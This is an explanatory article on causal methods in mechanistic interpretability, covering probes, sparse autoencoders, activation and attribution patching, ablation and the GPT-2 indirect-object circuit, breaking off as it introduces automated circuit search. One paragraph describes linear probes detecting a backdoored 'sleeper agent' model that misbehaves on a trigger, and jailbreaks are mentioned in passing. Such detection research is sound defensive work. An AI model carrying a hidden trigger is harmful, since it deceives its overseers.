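# Causal analysis of model behaviour and the search for patterns shared across neural network architectures

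## Networks, behaviour and what counts as a cause

Causal analysis of a neural network means experimenting on a trained model to find out what inside it produces a behaviour. A researcher changes the prompt, an intermediate value that the model computes, or the training data, and measures how the output changes. Most of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations, and most of it concerns language models.

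Causal analysis of model behaviour often comes with a more ambitious claim, known as the universality hypothesis, that separate networks of different sizes and designs perform the same task in the same way internally. This matters because analysing even one model is slow and expensive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that detailed findings may carry over between models if the models' internal representations match. If models share only the broad algorithm, even a complete account of one may not hold for another.

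### From text to prediction in a Transformer

The Transformer, a design from 2017, is the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the text gets a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP block, which works on every position separately. Both take in the current vector and add their output to it. The running total is the residual stream. For layer $\ell$, Barez and colleagues write it as

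$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. It follows that the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of everything that the components so far have added. This is why one can speak of a single component's contribution at all. The sum is less tidy than it looks, though. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that fits the additive picture only approximately. And every component takes the earlier contributions as its input, so removing one term from the sum also changes the terms that come after it.

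An attention module consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, maps the result back to the full width of the stream and adds it to the stream at the query's position. An MLP block uses a matrix to map the vector to a much wider one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in it (these numbers are the block's neurons) and uses a second matrix to map the result back to the original width.

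After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "The capital of France is", a working model gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Rome", and the difference between the two logits is convenient to measure. The intermediate numbers that the model computes for one input are its activations.

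### What changes in a state space model

A state space model (SSM) has another way of moving information along the text. The best-known example comes from Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*. It goes through the text from left to right and carries forward a hidden state of fixed size:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at position $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. The matrix $\bar A_t$ determines how much of the old state carries over, $\bar B_t$ determines how the new input enters the state, and $C_t$ determines how the state maps to the output.

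Earlier state space models used the same matrices at every position, and Gu and Dao attribute their poor performance on text to this. They illustrate the problem with Selective Copying, a task in which the model must repeat certain tokens scattered irregularly among filler. A model that applies the same rule at every position cannot keep those tokens and drop the filler. Mamba therefore uses the current token to compute the quantities that control writing, reading and decay. One of these quantities is a gate. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes how a high gate value nearly resets the state in favour of the new token, while a low value leaves the state almost unchanged.

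The designs differ most in how they store information about earlier tokens. A Transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its store grows with the text. *Mambalaya* (2026), a paper on making Mamba run faster, contrasts this uncompressed record with Mamba's compressed summary, which in the original version holds 16 numbers per input channel however long the text is. Other differences are smaller. Each Mamba block includes a step much like an MLP, although Mamba has no separate MLP blocks. Mamba therefore alternates between mixing information across tokens and transforming each token, a pattern that *Beyond State Capacity* likens to a Transformer's. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) notes that Mamba-2 connects the recurrence mathematically to a form of attention.

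Attention heads complicate comparisons between architectures. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that many of the units researchers study in Transformers, such as neurons and whole layers, have counterparts in other architectures, but that attention heads are the main exception. A Transformer and a Mamba model therefore cannot have the same attention head in common, and any mechanism they share has to be more abstract, such as moving the same information from one position to another.

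### Behaviour, and the limits of full access

In causal analysis, a behaviour is a measurable pattern in a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. For example, "the model declines at least 95% of the requests on this list" is a behaviour, and changing the list defines a different behaviour. "The model refuses harmful requests" is too loose to test because it doesn't specify which requests or how often the model must refuse them.

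The same behaviour can have different causes. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The cause may be an internal representation of toxicity, or it may be surface cues that tend to accompany toxic requests, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. If toxicity and those cues always occur together in the test requests, the refusal rate is the same either way. The two causes lead to different behaviour only when one is present without the other, as in a polite question about one of those groups.

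Networks are unusually good subjects for telling such causes apart. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages over studying brains, the first being that researchers can get the responses of all neurons to any number of stimuli. They can also set an activation to a chosen value, let the rest of the network run as usual, and then rerun the same input with everything restored. This lets them apply a strict notion of cause, such as the one Mueller and colleagues take from the philosopher David Lewis: an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred.

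Full access and a strict notion of cause are still not enough, as a study of a computer chip shows. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports experiments on an exact simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. The researchers could read and alter every one of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others.

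A "Donkey Kong transistor" passes Lewis's test, since the game starts with it and fails without it. But such transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which one game happens to need and another does not. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games. The causal effects were real, but they were not described in terms of adders, registers and instructions, which is how engineers understand the chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, which is a good argument for studying narrow behaviours. The chip was also easier to study than a language model, because textbooks already explained how it works. A language model's developers specify how it learns but not what it learns, so there is no such explanation to check findings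 against.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the scheme to interpretability, using refusal as their running example.

At the level of association, the researcher only observes. She runs many prompts, records which ones the model refuses, and tests whether the activations $h$ at some layer predict refusal $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. She cannot conclude that the layer computes refusal, or that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode some other property that affects both the activations and the refusal.

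An intervention overwrites the activations with chosen values $\tilde h$, written $do(h := \tilde h)$ in Pearl's notation. In activation patching, a common form of intervention, these values come from a run on another input. The researcher compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. If the rate changes, she can conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She cannot conclude that she has found the only refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may have the same effect, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to get past a model's refusals.

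A counterfactual question is about one particular run, such as what change to a model's activations would have made it refuse a harmful prompt that it complied with. Pearl's method for answering it is to infer the background conditions behind the run, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask whether it would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activations that it has for "The Colosseum is in". A yes would hold for this run, but it would not extend to other prompts or establish that layer 5 encodes location.

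Joshi and colleagues think that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional, because patching makes the change without a structural model, an explicit account of how the variables depend on one another. For claims about activations as such, however, the network seems to be its own structural model. The prompt and the weights determine the logits completely, so there are no hidden conditions to infer, and rerunning the network with one layer overwritten gives the counterfactual answer directly. Claims about concepts need further assumptions. "The model would have refused if it had registered the request as harmful" depends on which activations stand for registering harm, and reruns alone cannot establish that. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in Transformers.

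Papers are often worded more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the causal level of the method behind each claim with the level its wording suggests. For roughly half, the wording allows a stronger reading than the method supports. This figure is uncertain because it depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal claims, and they acknowledge that such verbs may only reflect the field's conventions.

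### Reading a property from activations

Probes show the gap between association and intervention most clearly. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a model's activations. If it does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use that information. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the common view that complex probes may pick up features the network does not use, while simple linear probes reveal features it does use. The claim about linear probes is too strong, because later layers can ignore even information that is easy to read.

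Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can detect a property that is useless for a model's task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then used a probe to classify tense as past or present from the encoders' output. Its accuracy was 78 to 83% for the encoders trained only on past-tense pairs and 80 to 83% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

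Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, the probe reached only 61 to 64%, but the two kinds of training again gave nearly the same result. Ravichander and colleagues also tested artificial strings, inserting the letter c into a random half of them. A probe could detect the letter well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task, but detection was worse in smaller encoders. All of these were small recurrent or bag-of-words models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current Transformers. However, a network of any architecture can carry information that its task does not require.

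The remedy is to intervene on what the probe has found. In amnesic probing, the researcher takes the direction $w$ that the probe has learned and removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If a model does worse at its task after researchers remove some information from it, that is evidence that it was using the information. Barez and colleagues warn that the score can mislead either way. It may drop because the removal also damaged other information, or stay the same because the network has the same information elsewhere.

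Researchers can also alter the information instead of deleting it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. Probes could read from the network's activations which tiles lay on which squares. One objection is that such correlations are easy to find. A harder test is to change the activation pattern that probes read as a black tile on e4 and see whether the network's moves suit the altered board.

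Probes are still useful when the only aim is detection. Barez and colleagues cite work on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector scored above 99% at identifying the triggered cases, where chance is 50%. That may be enough for an alarm, even if nobody knows how the model produces the behaviour.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

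A direction such as $w$ is an example of a feature, which is a direction or subspace in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input. They look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to mixed properties even when there are enough neurons for each property to have its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate the features. It turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from them as a weighted sum of learned directions. In the standard version, training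 minimises $\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, and the $\lambda$ term pushes most of the numbers in $z$ towards zero. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. This procedure does not intervene on the model, so a newly named SAE feature, like a probe, is evidence only at the level of association. A low reconstruction error also does not show that the features are identifiable, meaning that no other set of features would fit equally well.

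## Activation patching and the size of an effect

A probe or an SAE feature can suggest where to intervene in a network. Activation patching measures the effect of intervening there by overwriting an activation with its value from another input. Researchers exploring a model typically patch one component at a time. A component is any part of the network they can alter separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

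### Three runs and a ratio

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt while the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run. If the model's output shifts towards "Paris", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

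The usual yardstick is the logit difference (LD), here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 3 of the 5 units that separate the clean and corrupted runs, so the effect is 0.6. An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. The effect is negative when a component's clean activation pushes the model away from the right answer. The effects of separate components need not add up to 1, so an effect of 0.6 does not mean that the component contributes 60% of the total.

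*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that a patch can appear to have an effect just because it damages the model. In the same example, suppose a patch carries no information about the Eiffel Tower but damages the model so that it no longer favours either city. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0, and the formula gives an effect of 0.4. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem, because the logit for "Rome" has fallen and the logit for "Paris" has not risen.

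Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference more than other measures. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions roughly add up in logits too. Probabilities don't add up this way. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". In their corrupted runs the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so on average no patch could lower it by more than that. Using the logit difference, they detected both of the heads that an earlier study had found to hurt performance, but using probability they detected only one.

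### Restoring a component or corrupting it

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the restoring version denoising. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run, while noising tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour in a clean run. For noising, the numerator of the ratio becomes $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}$, so an effect of 1 means that corrupting this one component removes the whole behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by quality, uses noising by default, with a preferred answer as the clean input and a rejected answer as the corrupted one.

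The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. For example, in two toy networks, components A and B both take the prompt as input and pass their results to C, which produces the output. A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first network, C outputs 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, while in the second it outputs 1 only if both are. The two networks give the same outputs on these prompts, 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

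| Network | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | Output rises from 0 to 1: effect 1 | Output stays at 1: effect 0 |
| Both A and B are needed | Output stays at 0: effect 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0: effect 1 |

B gives the same results as A. A researcher who only restores components would therefore miss A and B when the network needs both, and one who only corrupts components would miss them when either is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda compare both cases to real Transformers. An attention head that depends on an earlier one resembles the case where the network needs both, and a backup head, which becomes active when researchers disable another head, resembles the case where either is enough.

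A component's measured effect also depends on its depth in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron alone brings it back, because the neuron's stored value already reflects the head's clean output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the corrupted prompt still lacks "Peace". So a component with a restoring effect of 1 may be only the last step of a longer computation.

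### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this way of measuring components into language model research from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Mueller and colleagues credit the paper with making causal methods popular in the field. In the standard illustration, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. Part of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin, the mediator, and part does not. In a network, the change of prompt corresponds to the drug, and a component corresponds to the aspirin.

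Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. Their outcome $y$ is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" after a prompt. For "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y \approx 0.14$. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y \approx 13.1$. Write $y_{a,b}$ for the ratio when the prompt contains word $a$ and the mediator has the activation it would have under word $b$. The three effects are then

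$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse},\text{nurse}}} - 1, \quad \mathrm{NDE} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\text{nurse}}}{y_{\text{nurse},\text{nurse}}} - 1, \quad \mathrm{NIE} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse},\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

The total effect (TE), about 93 here, is the result of changing the word and letting the rest of the model change with it. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the result of changing the word while holding the mediator at the value it had with the old word. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the result of keeping the old word but giving the mediator the value it has with the new word. This last intervention is an activation patch.

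It is tempting to assume that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. They do in a linear model, but in general they do so only if

$$y_{\text{man},\text{man}} - y_{\text{man},\text{nurse}} = y_{\text{nurse},\text{man}} - y_{\text{nurse},\text{nurse}}$$

The left side is what the "man" run loses when the mediator gets its old value, and the right side is what the "nurse" run gains when the mediator gets its new one. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to the total effect if and only if the corrupting and restoring tests give the same result. The results differ in both toy networks. Measured as a difference instead of a ratio, the total effect is 1 in each. With A as the mediator, the direct and indirect effects are both 1 in the network where either component is enough, and both 0 in the network that needs both components. Vig and colleagues found that the sum nevertheless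 came close to the total for the most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small.

The effects were also concentrated. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 heads together matched the effect of patching all 144. For single neurons, the separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while patching all neurons at once gave 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another, but their choice of measure probably explains much of the gap. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the logit difference, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. An effect of 112.3 corresponds to a rise of $\ln 113.3 \approx 4.7$ in the logit difference. If thousands of neurons each contributed a small share of that rise without interacting, their separate effects would also sum to about 4.7. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over many prompts.

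### Patching a single path

Overwriting a component changes the input of every later component that reads from it. Suppose head A affects the output and a later head B reads from A. A may act through B, or it may act on the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A gives the same result in both cases.

Path patching, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, can tell them apart. The researcher first runs the model on the original prompt and on another prompt, storing the activations. She then reruns the original prompt with the sending head set to its value from the other prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values, and records what the receiving component computes. In a last run on the original prompt, she sets only the receiving component to its recorded value. Any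 change in the output comes from what the sender passes to the receiver without another attention head in between.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, which each add their output to the residual stream. Writing out the whole computation gives the input a separate copy for each path:

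$$G = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

Normally all four copies are the same. To test the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, the researcher changes only $x_3$. Patching the output of $f_0$ as a whole would change both $x_1$ and $x_3$.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known account of how models continue repeated text, such as predicting "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In this account, one head labels each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" uses the labels to find what followed the current token last time. In a small two-layer model, the paths in the account explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect. Revising the account, mainly to let first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position, raised the figure to 49%. Patching whole heads would not have revealed which connections the original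 account lacked.

Tests at this level of detail take a lot of compute. Exact patching needs a new run for each connection on each prompt, and Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 direct connections between components in Gemma-2-2B, a fairly small model.

### Attribution patching and its errors

Single neurons are more numerous still. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all those runs with an estimate. For a component with activation $a$ and an output measure $L$, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of corrupting the component in a clean run is

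$$\hat I = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \nabla_a L \,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

The gradient $\nabla_a L$ gives the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation starts to move. Multiplying it by the full change in the activation assumes this rate stays constant throughout. One backward pass yields the gradients for every component at once, so the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

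The estimate fails when the rate is not constant. Attention weights are a common case, because they flatten near 0 and 1. When only one key changes, the weight on it is a sigmoid function of its score. If that score is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002. But the slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.03 instead of −0.995. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

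Another error arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If they are +10 and −9, the true effect is 1, but a 10% error in the indirect part can shrink the estimate to 0.1. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with a different layer's gradient set to zero each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They recommend using attribution patching to pick out candidates and exact patching to check them. The exact check catches overestimates, but a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero may never be checked.

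Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of effects. Factual recall was the worst task in every model where they compared it with others. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect 4.4 times. Most of the error comes from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

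$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \delta = a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation. These depend on everything downstream of the component, and the curvature of the component's own activation function hardly predicts them.

Adding this term to the estimate helps in most cases, especially when the calculation divides the change into several steps. With five steps, the error for Llama-3.1-8B on sentences like the one about John and Mary fell from 20% to under 4%. On factual recall it fell only from 53% to 49%. For Pythia-410M on the John-and-Mary task, a one-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, but using five steps brought it down to 18%.

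*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) approximates activation patching with less compute. It replaces the gradient used in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for distributing an output score back over the layers. This changes only the backward pass (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). RelP takes about as much compute as attribution patching, and Jafari and colleagues found that its results were closer to those of exact patching, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

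Averaging over more prompts does not reliably remove attribution patching's errors, because a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, therefore measure some components' effects exactly and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the rest. On factual completion, corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79%. On a single prompt in Gemma-2-9B, the gain was smaller, 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

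### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another input. If that input is a chosen corrupted prompt, resampling is the same as the corrupting test.

The choice of replacement activation can greatly change the size of the effect. For example, a head might add 5.5 to the logit difference on the prompt under study, 5 on average and 4.5 on the corrupted prompt. If no other component uses its output, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 5.5, mean ablation by 0.5 and resampling from the corrupted prompt by 1. Most of the zero-ablation effect comes from a constant that the head adds regardless of the prompt. This constant may be essential to the model, but it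 does little to explain how the model tells these prompts apart.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument for preferring resampling to both, because zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that occur in practice. Zero ablation is still an option when there is no suitable second prompt, and *reward-lens* offers it for such cases.

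### How the corrupted prompt fixes the question

Patching can detect only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where it represents the language. To find what makes the model recall a city instead of a country, a researcher can compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". Swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a question about which country someone leads will not reveal a component that registers the topic of political leaders, even if the model needs it, because the topic is the same in both prompts.

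Zhang and Nanda found that this matters in practice. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching detected at most one of the three. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with other names, almost every version of the method found all three. Both results are correct, because the first change alters which name is repeated and the second alters the names themselves.

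Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. An influential study of factual recall used this method and located recall in the early and middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the analysis on GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in those layers was two to five times higher with noise than when they swapped the prompt's subject for another. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing and recommend swapping words where possible, but they do not dismiss the earlier result. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

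For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt, which help to narrow down what each component tracks. To check a finished explanation, they instead advise varying everything the explanation mentions, corrupting all the components it leaves out, and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

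## Circuits and how they are tested

Patching components one at a time shows which of them affect a behaviour, but not how they work together. To explain that, researchers treat the network as a graph and look for a circuit, a small subgraph that produces the behaviour. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each component to any later component that reads its output. Because all components share the residual stream, there are many edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small.

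To test a circuit, researchers run the whole model on a clean prompt and overwrite everything outside the circuit, often with activations from a corrupted prompt. In the edge-by-edge version that Hanna and colleagues use, the input to a component $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ in this run and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The number $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. With every edge in the circuit, this is just the model reading the clean prompt, and with none it is the model reading the corrupted one.

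*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. Whether a subgraph counts as a circuit therefore depends on how it is tested. Tests that keep all of a component's outgoing edges are much easier to pass than tests that keep only the selected ones.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

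The standard example is the circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* described in 2022 for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). In the earlier example, John and Mary go to the store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to supply "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers concluded that 26 heads, in seven classes, solve the task roughly by finding all the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that remains.

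They started at the logits and worked backwards with path patching, using corrupted prompts that contain three unrelated names. Three late heads, which they called name movers, had a large positive direct effect on the logit difference. From the last position, these heads attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

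The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four earlier heads, which attend to the second "John". Patching these four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the four heads normally steer attention away from the repeated name. The researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. These heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.

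The S-inhibition heads get their information from heads that are active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads, which also continue repeated text, attend to the token just after the first "John", using labels from previous token heads. Both routes supply the position of the first "John". When the researchers altered only this position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, it fell less than 8% as much.

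The researchers found the last class when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight backup name movers had taken over, a form of self-repair. The account is incomplete because it covers only attention heads, and the model fails at the task if researchers knock out all the MLP blocks after the first.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but the task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with.

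### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the researcher knocks out everything outside circuit $C$, let $M$ be the full model, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit without the components in $K$.

A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 3.10 of the original 3.56, or 87%. Many later papers use a normalised version,

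$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, then $f = 0.8$. The value can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer may score higher than the model. It is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

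Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out any of the mechanism. Suppose a model $M$ has two identical routes, A and B, and either one alone gives a logit difference $F$ of 4. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, since $F(M) = F(A) = 4$, but it misses half of the mechanism. The completeness criterion therefore requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of a circuit $C$. In this example, knocking out A reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0, while the model still reaches 4 through B, so the incompleteness score is 4.

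Minimality requires that, for every component $v$ in the circuit $C$, there is some set $K$ of other components for which the score $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. In a circuit that contains both A and B, removing an essential part of A has no effect while B still works. Once B is knocked out, removing that part lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so the part belongs in the circuit. Minimality excludes a head if removing it never changes the result, whatever else is missing.

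The IOI circuit did reasonably well on minimality, although some heads contributed only about 1% of the full logit difference. It did worse on completeness. Knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a greedy search found a subset with a score of 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would have looked better on faithfulness alone, but even random knockouts showed that it was incomplete.

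### Automated search: ACDC and EAP-IG

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm called ACDC that automates the search for edges:

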